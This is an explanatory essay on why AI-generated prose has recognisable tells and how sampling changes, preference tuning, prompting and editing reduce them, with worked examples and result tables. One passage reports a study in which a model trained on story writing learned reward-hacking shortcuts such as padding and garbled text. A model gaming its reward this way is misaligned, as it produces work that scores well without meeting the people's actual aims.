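Some dislike of AI prose comes from its reputation. Linguists call it enregisterment when people come to hear a set of language features as typical of a certain kind of speaker or source. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) traces the term to Asif Agha, who studied how Received Pronunciation became the accent of the English upper class. The accent gained prestige through boarding schools, novels, newspapers and a few centuries of commentary on how people spoke, not because it was better than other accents.

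The same process can make a feature unpopular. Writers used em dashes and "not X but Y" for centuries with little objection. Then readers noticed them in chatbots' answers and began to mock them, and some people now avoid them in their own writing. The association with chatbots doesn't have to be accurate, and it can last after a model drops the habit, as it has with GPT-6 Astra and the em dash. But Linguist in the Wild suggests that a chatbot's fluent, corporate tone may still sound competent in some workplaces.

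This kind of dislike affects people who already wrote that way before AI did. Alexander quotes an essay by a Kenyan writer who learned English composition for a school exam that rewarded proverbs, elaborate vocabulary and formal structure. The writer's prose now strikes readers as machine-written because they have learned to associate its features with AI.

Enregisterment could also explain why complaints continue after developers remove a well-known sign of AI writing. If readers object to a phrase because it marks a text as AI, they will object to its replacement once they learn to recognise that too. Read expects tastes to keep changing and wonders how long it will be before readers prefer run-on sentences to em dashes. Juzek and Ward's raters in India may have been reacting to reputation, since they clearly disliked "delve" but not the less notorious overused words. But reputation cannot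 explain every complaint, because OpenAI's researchers listed long, hedging answers among InstructGPT's faults in early 2022, before most of the public had used a chatbot.

### A test over several weeks

To separate tiredness from reputation, researchers would need ratings from the same people before and after long exposure. They could recruit several hundred people who rarely use chatbots and give them an assistant for eight weeks. One group's assistant would have a harmless habit that isn't on any list of AI tells, such as ending explanations with a particular phrase. A second group would get the same information from an assistant without the habit. A third group would also use the assistant without the habit, but would see the phrase as often as the first group did, in a daily newsletter by a human writer.

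All three groups would choose between paired texts that differed only in the phrase, without being told who wrote them, at the start, every two weeks and at the end. If the first and third groups liked the phrase initially and came to dislike it equally, while the second group's opinion stayed the same, repetition would be the cause. Developers would then know that single comparisons overrate such habits. If only the first group turned against the phrase, the more likely reason would be that they associated it with a machine. If nobody turned against it, the case that ordinary readers are content with the prose would be much stronger.

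Including MFA-trained readers would also show whether expertise comes partly from exposure. If it does, the general readers' choices should move towards the experts' over the weeks.

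## Can changes to the model remove the patterns?

Developers can change how a program selects words from a model's probabilities, or they can retrain the model. Either approach can make a known phrase almost disappear, but it is harder to do this without making the writing worse in other ways or causing the model to overuse another phrase (displacement). New telltale patterns in recent versions of GPT and Claude suggest that displacement is a real risk. A successful fix is also weak evidence about the original cause unless it affects only one possible cause.

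### Why a higher temperature does not help

The simplest way to try to get more variety is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. But most of those tokens are wrong. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90%, ten other good words 9% between them, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens the last 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the top word falls to 30% and the good alternatives rise to 14%, while the unsuitable tokens rise to 56%.

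Programs usually guard against this by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. They may keep a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k), the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a fixed total (top-p), or every token with at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability (min-p). In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any such cut-off could separate good tokens from bad ones. At various points in a text, they tried many possible next tokens, had the model finish the text after each one, and had another model judge the results. Good tokens were scattered among bad ones far down the ranking, so a cut-off that kept most of the good ones also let in many bad ones.

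A strict cut-off avoids the bad tokens but also removes some good ones, and these losses multiply over a text. If it keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten points, only 11% of the good texts remain possible.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to keep only good tokens for the first two steps. This raised the diversity score to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 with no filter. The models can therefore produce good alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. The study covers 14 models but does not identify which training stage made these alternatives unlikely, so it is compatible with all four explanations.

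Raising the temperature is a particularly poor way to remove tells because it affects every word. A developer who does this to stop a model from writing "tapestry" also makes its verbs and facts more random.

### Backing up when a banned phrase appears

Banning individual tokens is more direct, but it also blocks unrelated words. *Antislop* gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also bans every other word that starts with that token. Banning 2,000 patterns this way made a model's writing unusable.

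The Antislop sampler avoids the problem by waiting until a whole phrase has appeared. To decide what to ban, the researchers compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model with human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used phrases about a heart that "hammered" against someone's ribs 1,192 times as often as the human writers did. It used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often, though a ratio that large depends on the name being almost absent from the human writing. Of the 67 models compared, 69% had a voice "barely above a whisper" among their 40 most overused three-word patterns (ignoring small words).

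As the model writes, the program scans the text for banned patterns. When it finds one, it goes back to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and samples a new token. The setting s ranges from 0, which allows the pattern, to 1, which effectively bans it.

Suppose a model has just written "The garden is a vibrant tapestry", with s set to 0.2 and a min-p filter of 0.1. When the last word was drawn, "tapestry" had a probability of 60%, "place" 15% and "mix" 10%. The program cuts the 60% to 0.6%, which makes "place" the most likely token. The filter then removes every token less than a tenth as likely as "place", including "tapestry". The program draws "place" or "mix" and continues from there.

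The same settings allow the word when it is needed. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "mural", 0.05%. The program reduces "tapestry" to 0.99%, but "mural" has about a twentieth of that probability, so the filter removes it. The program then keeps "tapestry" and does not apply the ban at that point.

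With a complete ban, the sampler removed every listed pattern from Gemma's stories, and GPT-5 rated their quality slightly higher than before. With a partial ban (s = 0.4), it removed about 90% of the patterns in ordinary writing but allowed them when a prompt required them. It can also detect sentence structures, and it eliminated "not X, but Y" constructions from a small Qwen model's writing.

The main drawback is speed, because the sampler may back up hundreds of times in one text. With 1,000 banned patterns, output per second fell by 69%, so a text took about three times as long. With 8,000, it fell by 96%. The sampler works the same way regardless of why a phrase became common, so its success does not support one explanation over another.

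### Training the ban into the model

Each time the sampler backs up, it can record a training example. *Antislop* uses these examples in a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each example contains the prompt and an unfinished text, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"; the rejected token, "Elara"; and several plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

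FTPO changes logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For an alternative c and a rejected token r, the main part of the loss is:

log(1 + exp(m − (y_c − y_r)))

Here y_c is the logit of the alternative token, y_r is the logit of the rejected token, and m is the lead that y_c should have over y_r. Training reduces the loss by raising y_c and lowering y_r. A weight shrinks this term as the lead grows, and the term falls to zero when the lead reaches m. With the default m of 2, this happens once the alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token.

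Two penalties limit the side effects. One applies to the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives, but only when they move beyond a certain range. The other applies to any movement in the other tokens' logits. In one run on Gemma, the rejected tokens' logits fell by 3.9 on average and the alternatives' rose by 1.2, while the rest fell by only 0.3.

Ordinary DPO can train on the same examples, but it raises only one alternative at a time and never switches off. Its updates weaken as the preferred token pulls ahead, but with β = 0.1 they weaken slowly. After the odds have shifted a thousandfold, each update still pushes with two-thirds of its original force. The logits keep moving long after the banned phrase has become rare, which can damage the rest of the model's writing. The table shows results for Gemma:

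| Method | Patterns on the list | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality (out of 100) | Variety of words (original = 100) | School maths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% |

GPT-5 gave the quality scores, so they may not match human readers' opinions. On a separate test with stories of about 30,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the original model 51.3, the FTPO model with 8,000 patterns 52.3, and the corresponding DPO model 26.9. Raising β to 1 protected DPO's output quality, but with a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO then removed only 75% of them, compared with 94% for FTPO. When the researchers disabled FTPO's switch-off, the quality score fell to 19.6 and the model began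 repeating single words.

FTPO also had drawbacks. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with 2,000 patterns, though it did not fall with 8,000. Llama 3.3 70B became so prone to repetition after training that the researchers changed only its output layer, which reduced the listed patterns by 66%.

These reductions count only the patterns on the list, so they don't show whether the model has started overusing others instead. If a model names 80% of its princesses Elara, 10% Lyra and 10% something else, banning only Elara could leave half of them named Lyra. FTPO reduces this risk by promoting several alternatives together. The software can also look for patterns that become overused after the first ban, but in the published settings for Gemma with 2,000 patterns, it adds none of them to the list. Encouragingly, the retrained Gemma's list of overused phrases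 resembled those of human authors more closely than any other tested model's. However, that comparison uses the phrases' ranking, which doesn't show how heavily the model overuses them.

DPO removed about 80% of the listed patterns, despite the damage it did. So preference tuning doesn't have to produce these patterns, and it can teach a model to avoid one when the comparisons isolate it. Ordinary comparisons of whole answers rarely isolate a single pattern. The result doesn't show whether the patterns originally came from raters, reward models or training examples.

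Displacement is easier to see when researchers look for new faults during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists the penalties its method added while a model learned to write stories. The method added a penalty at step 10 for dialogue that sounded profound but went in circles, at step 15 for garbled text, and at step 25 for stories padded with extra scenes and epilogues. It later added another penalty for much the same padding.

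We would expect these faults if the second explanation is right, because a model trained to score well will keep learning shortcuts. Suppressing one fault may not have caused the next, since the reward may have favoured all of them from the start. Either way, removing a single bad reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins, may leave others in place.

### Preferring good answers that are rare

Banning phrases does not help if a model keeps telling the same story in different words. *Diverse Preference Optimization* introduces DivPO, which addresses this by changing how developers choose pairs for DPO. A model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers often use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the rarest of the high-scoring answers and the most common of the low-scoring ones.

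A setting called ρ determines how close an answer's score has to be to the top or bottom of the range. If scores range from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, any answer that scores at least 7 can be the preferred one. Developers can judge an answer's rarity by the probability that the model gives it, by how common its words are among the other answers, or by asking another model.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city and occupation. It used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The number of distinct names, cities and occupations averaged 24% of the number of valid answers. Raising the temperature sharply reduced the quality of the answers. Training the model with DPO on its own fresh answers lowered the average from 24% to 9%, but training it the same way with DivPO raised it to 54%.

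In another test, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" 11 times in 16 lists, while the DivPO model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared five times.

The 74.6% increase applies only to these lists, although the paper's summary describes it as an increase in "story diversity". When the original Llama model turned the words into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. DivPO changed the ideas for the stories but not the model that wrote them, so this test could not show whether DivPO reduces tells.

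DivPO's success supports part of the third explanation. It uses the same loss as DPO, but its training pairs are chosen partly by how often the model gives similar answers. This change reversed much of the narrowing, so the loss does not make a model concentrate on a few answers regardless of which pairs it is trained on.

### One model in six roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds variety into reinforcement learning with a method called MoDA. MoDA gives a single model six roles through the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", which don't describe a personality. For each training prompt, the model writes one answer in each role, and the reward for an answer depends partly on how much it differs from the other five.

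An answer must first pass a quality check. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The minimum score for new answers is:

τ = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

Here α controls how strict the check is. The threshold depends on the prompt, so answers to a hard prompt don't have to score as highly as answers to an easy one. An answer that passes earns a bonus based on its similarity to its nearest neighbour among the other five:

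bonus = (1 − highest similarity) / 2

Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time. If two answers both compare time to a river and have a similarity of 0.9, each gets a bonus of 0.05. If another answer compares time to a thief and its similarity to its nearest neighbour is 0.4, it gets a bonus of 0.3. Nonsense might be even less similar to the other answers, but it would fail the quality check and get no bonus. Because each bonus depends only on the nearest neighbour, one unusual answer cannot raise the bonus for five similar ones.

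The full reward combines a quality score with this bonus, then subtracts penalties for excessive length, broken formatting and switching to another language. Without these penalties, a model could seem more varied by answering in Chinese or adding irrelevant detail. GRPO then makes the answers with above-average rewards in each group more likely.

For Qwen3 8B, the average distance between answers to new open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 after DivPO. When the researchers asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%.

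The results were weaker in other experiments. When the model had to propose future scientific papers, diversity barely changed and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. A version that reasoned before answering became much more varied on NoveltyBench, a test of creative answers, but its quality score there fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

MoDA tests the third explanation more directly than DivPO does. Training with the quality reward alone made the answers less varied than those from the original model with the same six role instructions. Adding the diversity bonus produced much more variety with the same training prompts and reward model. Rewarding each answer separately therefore contributed to the sameness in this experiment. Training with a diversity reward alone produced the most variety but badly damaged accuracy.

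The tests did not measure new verbal habits, and a published example seems to show one. When asked six times for a well-received book, the original model always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The trained model named six different books, but they included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. MoDA also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does little to discourage a phrase that appears once in every article. Users get the extra variety only if a program assigns the roles; otherwise the model gives its standard single answer.

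*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies a similar group reward to fiction, after further training the model on creative writing. The reward covers genre, style, tone and names, and the paper reports large gains in diversity with little loss of quality. Rewarding varied style addresses the complaints about AI prose more directly, but a group of stories can differ in style and still share a few stock phrases.

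### Learning from professional editors

More variety helps little if every answer is padded. To penalise padding and clichés, a reward model needs comparisons in which one version lacks them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, got such comparisons from professional writers' edits of AI paragraphs. They had 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions, with quality scores from 1 to 10, and used 1,000 for training. Both versions of a paragraph follow the same instruction and cover largely the same material, so the reward model has to score them on the writing.

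The new reward model averaged 74% accuracy across five collections containing 4,729 judgements of writing quality, compared with 60% for a leading general reward model and 41% for GPT-4o, which often rated AI text above human writing. One collection inflates the new model's average because it only required telling AI text from human text, which a commercial AI detector also did perfectly. On pairs from the editing study, the new model was right 73% of the time and the general one 54%. On crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, the new model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, so learning the taste of professional writers did not help it predict the choices of ordinary users.

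Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose between revisions. GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B wrote a first draft, a version of the same model fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random revision and the chosen revision for each of 100 drafts. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. A writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when its scores for two versions were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

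These results support the claim in the second explanation that general reward models miss faults that matter to skilled readers. They also show that different comparisons can reduce the problem. But the researchers did not use the new reward model to train an assistant. Reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to exploit scoring errors than choosing the best of 20 revisions does. An assistant can respond to a corrected reward by developing a different fault, as Lamparth and colleagues found with length. The researchers also did not check whether the chosen revisions shared new tells.

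Some filler may also come from a lack of material. When prompts contained about 30 words, the language models received median scores of 4.8 to 6.6 from a later version of the reward model. With 150 to 200 words of detail about the content, the newest models reached about 7.0. Creative writing students given the same details scored 8.6. These scores come only from the reward model, which was trained partly on high-scoring examples by published authors. Still, they suggest that better writing requires detailed material as well as a penalty for bad writing.

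### Imitating more varied examples

If sameness comes from the training examples, more varied examples should reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers did so for survey questions and programming problems. Their collision ratio, R, is the probability that two of a model's answers match, divided by the same probability for people. When R is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more survey answers, the median R for all four models was within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets sometimes increased sameness. One Qwen model's R started close to 1 but rose to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. For programs, where similar structures counted as partial matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and all moved closer to 1.

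Neither test involved prose, and the researchers' theorem is too loose to be useful for long texts. It limits the gap between the two matching probabilities to the square root of the KL divergence between human and model answers, which adds up over the tokens in an answer. At an average of 0.001 per token, a 300-token story has a total divergence of 0.3, so the limit on the gap is about 0.55, when the largest possible gap is 1. The models fine-tuned on single authors' books did lose much of the usual AI style, but readers judged only one excerpt from each, so the experiment did not measure variety.

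More fine-tuning can also reduce variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that models became less varied as they imitated more examples from ordinary post-training data. The models that fitted these examples best also wrote the least varied stories. Both results make sense if models reproduce the variety of the examples they imitate, whether high or low. This supports the fourth explanation, because supervised fine-tuning made the stories less varied before any preference tuning.

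Springer and colleagues propose a way to keep the base model's range of subjects. They label its training documents with features such as the topic, the field and the people involved. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write answers that fit their labels, but not which labels to choose. When a user makes a request, the model first writes labels and then an answer to match. It can therefore choose subjects much as the base model would while writing in the style of an assistant.

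In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Developers would have to label the documents and include the labels in base training, so they could not easily add the method to a finished model. The researchers measured features such as characters, locations, genre and imagery but did not count overused phrases, so a model trained this way might still describe each new subject with the same clichés.

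## What prompting and editing can and cannot do

Most chatbot users can only change their prompts or edit the answers, because they cannot retrain the model or control how it samples words.

A short request for a long text tends to produce filler. Suppose a volunteer asks a chatbot for an 800-word article about the Harbour Street tool library, but doesn't say what it charges, how many people use it or what they borrow. The model can invent these facts, or it can write sentences that would be true of almost any tool library, such as that borrowing saves money and brings neighbours together. The model is also more likely to produce general sentences like these because they resemble thousands of existing texts. There are only a few such points to make, so to reach 800 words the model has to repeat them or move on to broader subjects, such as the value of community. A chatbot that searches the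 web may find some of the missing facts, but not those that exist only in the library's records.

Wikipedia's volunteer-written guide to signs of AI writing describes a similar loss of detail in biographies. The "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", a phrase that would fit any successful manufacturer.

Users try to get better prose by banning particular words, describing the style they want, giving the model samples to imitate, or supplying the facts.

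### Banned names and their replacements

A prompt can ask a model not to use a phrase, but it can't block the phrase as the Antislop sampler can. Anyone can try a prompt ban, though, and its effects are easy to count.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested eight ways of generating stories to see which produced the most varied character names. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. In the main experiment, every story had to include five pictograms in a set order, which the model received as an image or as a list of words. The stories contained 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 had proper names.

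The researchers measured repetition with the Slop Ratio, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number who have name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Leo and the other four each have a unique name, the ratio is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16%. The formula doesn't depend on a list of bad names, so it also detects newly overused ones.

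With a plain request, the average was about 7%. The table shows how much each alternative changed it, and how many characters in the English stories had a first name found in American birth records:

| Method | Change in Slop Ratio (percentage points) | Real first names |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 52% |
| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 46% |
| Ban on the model's 20 most common names | −5.1 | 20% |
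| Placeholders in the story, names added afterwards | −4.3 | 39% |
| Reviewer that sends back overused names | −6.0 | 38% |
| Placeholders, then five candidate sets of names | −6.2 | 43% |
| Candidate sets, with a penalty for common names | −6.5 | 44% |
| Candidate sets, with common names rejected | −6.7 | 44% |

The vague instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. The ratio rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase was within the margin of error.

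Banning specific names worked better, though models then repeated other names more often. To measure this, Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the Slop Ratio into matches between common names, which had made up at least 2% of a model's characters under the plain request, and matches between all other names. They left out Llama 3.3, which rarely named its characters. In the other 19 models, the ban reduced the part from common names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the part from other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, had called 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories. After the ban, it called 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam.

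Lists of banned names cut total repetition by more than three-quarters, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues understate the benefit when they conclude that such lists "do not remove slop". But nearly nine-tenths of the remaining repetition came from newly overused names, and many of the replacements were invented. In German stories, the share of real names fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 did worst. Given a list of banned names, it named its characters much more often, calling 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

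In the most successful method, which uses no fixed list, the model first writes the story with placeholders instead of names. It then proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability, as in verbalized sampling. A program looks up how common each name was under the plain request and how common it has been in the current run, and uses the higher figure. It rejects any set that contains a name at 2% or above, then picks the most probable of the remaining sets. If none remain, it picks the set whose names are least common overall.

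Suppose a story has one character, and the model proposes Elara with a probability of 50%, Kaelen with 30% and Ruth with 20%. If Elara made up 18% of the names in the earlier stories and Kaelen has reached 3% in this run, the program rejects both and uses Ruth. The version with a penalty multiplies each probability by exp(−10s), where s is the name's share, and then draws at random. Elara would still have a 16% chance, Kaelen 44% and Ruth 40%.

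Placeholders and candidate sets cut the Slop Ratio by 89% without any check on the names. Rejecting common names as well brought the reduction to 95%, from 7.3% to 0.4%. The running count reduced repetition across stories. Without it, each request started with no record of earlier names, and a small Qwen model named between 9% and 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. With the count, Elara stopped being the most common name during the run.

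The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as a plain request, and the ban uses 1.3 times as many. It is also unclear whether readers notice the difference. Three people, including the lead researcher, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. The majority found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where it had a preference, but found the plain-request stories more creative in seven of ten pairs. Neither result is statistically significant.

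A running count is useful to a company that generates thousands of stories, but someone who wants one story can choose the names themselves. The method would also be harder to apply to phrases, because a program can replace Elara with Ruth without changing the rest of the sentence, while removing a stock phrase usually means rewriting the sentence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the first four words of sentences were repetitive too. The instruction to avoid clichés did little to reduce this repetition, and in one case it raised the concentration from 32.5% to 53.8%.

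### Reducing "not X but Y"

In classical rhetoric, epanorthosis means going back over one's words to correct them, often by replacing a word with a stronger one. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, treats "not X but Y" and "This is not a course. It is a journey" as examples. Boggia counted such constructions in English texts by people and by three sizes of Claude. The prompts given to Claude did not mention the construction. The table gives the rate per 10,000 words, with the number of passages, each a few hundred words long, in brackets.

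| Genre | Human writers | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 (21) | 1.4 (18) |
| Journalism | 2.4 (128) | 2.0 (28) |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 (47) | 7.8 (18) |
| Fiction | 7.5 (84) | 4.1 (18) |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 (75) | 1.3 (21) |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 (71) | 22.0 (18) |
| Speeches | 14.9 (19) | 33.5 (17) |
| Promotional text | – | 26.4 (18) |

In speeches, the models used the construction about twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it much less often. These were the only differences significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches were by figures such as Lincoln and Jefferson, and the human essays were all by John Stuart Mill, so modern writers might use the construction at different rates.

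The counting program may also understate the models' excess. When two people checked an Italian version of it, 82% of the constructions it had found in model text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version makes similar mistakes, it overstates the human rates much more than the models'.

Boggia then tested a one-line instruction that told Claude to write affirmatively and gave examples of the constructions to avoid. The test used 72 Italian texts, 12 for each combination of genre and prompt. With the instruction, the rate of these constructions fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. It fell from 32.3 to 16.8 in promotional text, but that drop could be due to chance. The two larger models stopped using the constructions altogether, while the smallest used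 them about half as often.

The result contrasts with the instruction to avoid clichéd names, which failed. One likely reason is that Boggia identified the unwanted pattern and told the model what to do instead, whereas a model asked to avoid clichés has to determine what counts as one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Other methods also reduced the construction, but in even smaller tests with two prompts per genre. Picking the best of six answers lowered the average rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft lowered it to zero. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 797 plainly worded answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Earlier DPO training on 570 pairs raised that model's rate slightly.

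Boggia recommends aiming for the human rate in each genre. That rate is above zero, and writers sometimes need the construction to correct a real misunderstanding. With the fine-tuning applied at three-quarters strength, the Qwen model's essays came close to the rate in Boggia's small sample of human Italian prose. But none of these tests checked whether the models had started to overuse some other construction instead.

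### Descriptions, samples and facts

A description of good style is harder to test, because following it takes judgement. For their study of professional editing, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked the models to aim for nuance, simplicity and subtext, and to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The answers were still full of clichés. The researchers did not test the same prompts without these instructions, so the instructions may still have helped. Wikipedia's editors also report that models often drift into advertising language even when users ask for an encyclopedic style.

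Samples can show features that are difficult to describe, such as a writer's rhythm. In the experiment on literary imitation, readers with MFA training did not favor the imitations produced with samples in the prompt, but they did favor those produced by fine-tuning on an author's complete works. The prompts also included a description of the style and an outline of the content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the samples. Samples also do not give a model information about a new subject.

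Supplying content helps with a different problem, the similarity of stories to one another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left out the five pictograms, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names barely reduced the similarity of stories written without pictograms, from 0.312 to 0.309. Pictograms are not facts, but the result suggests that requiring a few details can increase variety more than a general warning against clichés.

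Supplying facts also helps with non-fiction because a model that doesn't know the tool library's annual fee cannot report it accurately. The model can still surround those facts with filler, so a user who supplies five facts should ask for only as much text as they can support, which may be 100 words instead of 800. None of these experiments compared all four kinds of instruction on the same task.

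### What professional editors change

To study editing, Chakrabarty and colleagues took paragraphs from publications such as The New Yorker and The New York Times. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a one-sentence question, and three models answered the questions in about 200 words each. The eighteen professional writers then edited the answers.

The most common reasons for an edit were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). About three-quarters of the edits replaced a passage with one of similar length. Another 18% mainly removed text, and 8% mainly added it.

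Some replacements changed the content as well as the wording. One model had described "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The editor wrote instead that the character needed time to think, and added "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black", which tells the reader what was unsaid. The editor could invent this detail because the paragraph was fiction, but in a news article someone would have had to find it out.

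Paragraphs that the writers rated highly needed fewer edits for clichés and awkward wording than lower-rated ones, but about as many for unnecessary explanation and lack of detail.

A paragraph could be edited correctly in more than one way. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs made averages of 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 changes. The passages they selected overlapped by 57% on average, but by only 23% when a match also required them to identify the same fault.

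The researchers then had each model edit its own paragraphs. The model first marked the passages that needed work, using examples of the writers' edits. With five examples, the best models' markings overlapped with a writer's by 46%, and using 25 examples did not increase the overlap. The model then rewrote each marked passage, guided by 25 examples of how writers had fixed the same kind of fault.

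Twelve of the writers ranked the original paragraph, a writer's edit and the model's edit, without knowing which was which. They gave 600 rankings, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. In half of the rankings, the model had worked from a writer's markings instead of its own:

| Version | Average rank, model's markings | Average rank, writer's markings |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's edit | 1.47 | 1.53 |
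| Model's edit | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Original | 2.55 | 2.47 |

The models' edits were clearly better than their first drafts, but worse than the writers' edits. Having a writer mark the faults made no difference, so the models' main weakness was rewriting the passages, not finding the faults.

The models were good at simplifying ornate sentences and deleting comments tacked on to the end. They were worst at adding detail. In a piece of food writing, one model tried to improve a vague sentence about a serving dish by adding, "The golden crust cradles a sea of silky custard". This is more vivid, but the model had no information about the crust. Current models may edit better than these 2024 ones, but they would still need that information.

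### Wikipedia's signs and its rule on AI text

Removing signs of AI writing can make a text harder to check without making it more accurate. Wikipedia's guide lists habits such as exaggerating a subject's importance, praising it like a travel brochure, and ending sentences with phrases like "highlighting its significance". It warns editors not to treat these habits as the whole problem. In one example, an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide cited news coverage as proof of the restaurant's importance, but the source did not exist. An editor who only toned down the language would have left the false reference in place.

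The list is not meant to ban words. An earlier version, which FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces, told readers that "No one is taking your em-dashes away". The guide also warns against false accusations. Detection software makes mistakes, and people who rarely use chatbots do little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Heavy users were right about 90% of the time in one study, and the guide infers that a heavy user who labels ten pages as AI-written is probably wrong about one of them.

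That estimate can be far too low, because the share of accusations that are false depends on how much of the text is AI-written. Suppose a reader who is right 90% of the time checks 1,000 pages, of which 50 are by AI. The reader correctly flags 45 of the AI pages but also flags 95 of the 950 human pages, so about two-thirds of the accusations are false.

Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-generated content in March 2026. The previous guideline only prohibited using a model to create new articles from scratch. The new one, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates to 20 March, also prohibits using a model to write or rewrite any part of an article. More than 40 editors joined the discussion, and the great majority supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

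There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know the language well enough to check the result. They may also ask a model to improve their own writing, as long as they review its suggestions and it adds no content. An early version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allowed models to "suggest refinements". A later version, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), narrows this to "basic copyedits" and warns that a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

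The guideline also protects people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should not reject an article for its style alone. They should check whether it follows Wikipedia's content policies and look at the author's recent edits.

### A paragraph edited in three passes

The following paragraph, invented for this example, is the kind of answer the volunteer might receive about the tool library. It has 92 words:

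> The Harbour Street tool library is more than just a place to borrow equipment. It's a vibrant hub where neighbours come together to share, learn and grow. Since opening its doors, it has played a vital role in the community, making a meaningful difference to people from all walks of life. By giving residents access to a wide range of tools, it saves them money, reduces waste and fosters a sense of connection. This isn't just about drills and ladders; it's about people. As demand grows, its future looks brighter than ever.

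An editor starts by cutting what repeats, which leaves 31 words:

> The Harbour Street tool library gives residents access to a wide range of tools. It saves them money, reduces waste and plays a vital role in the community. Demand is growing.

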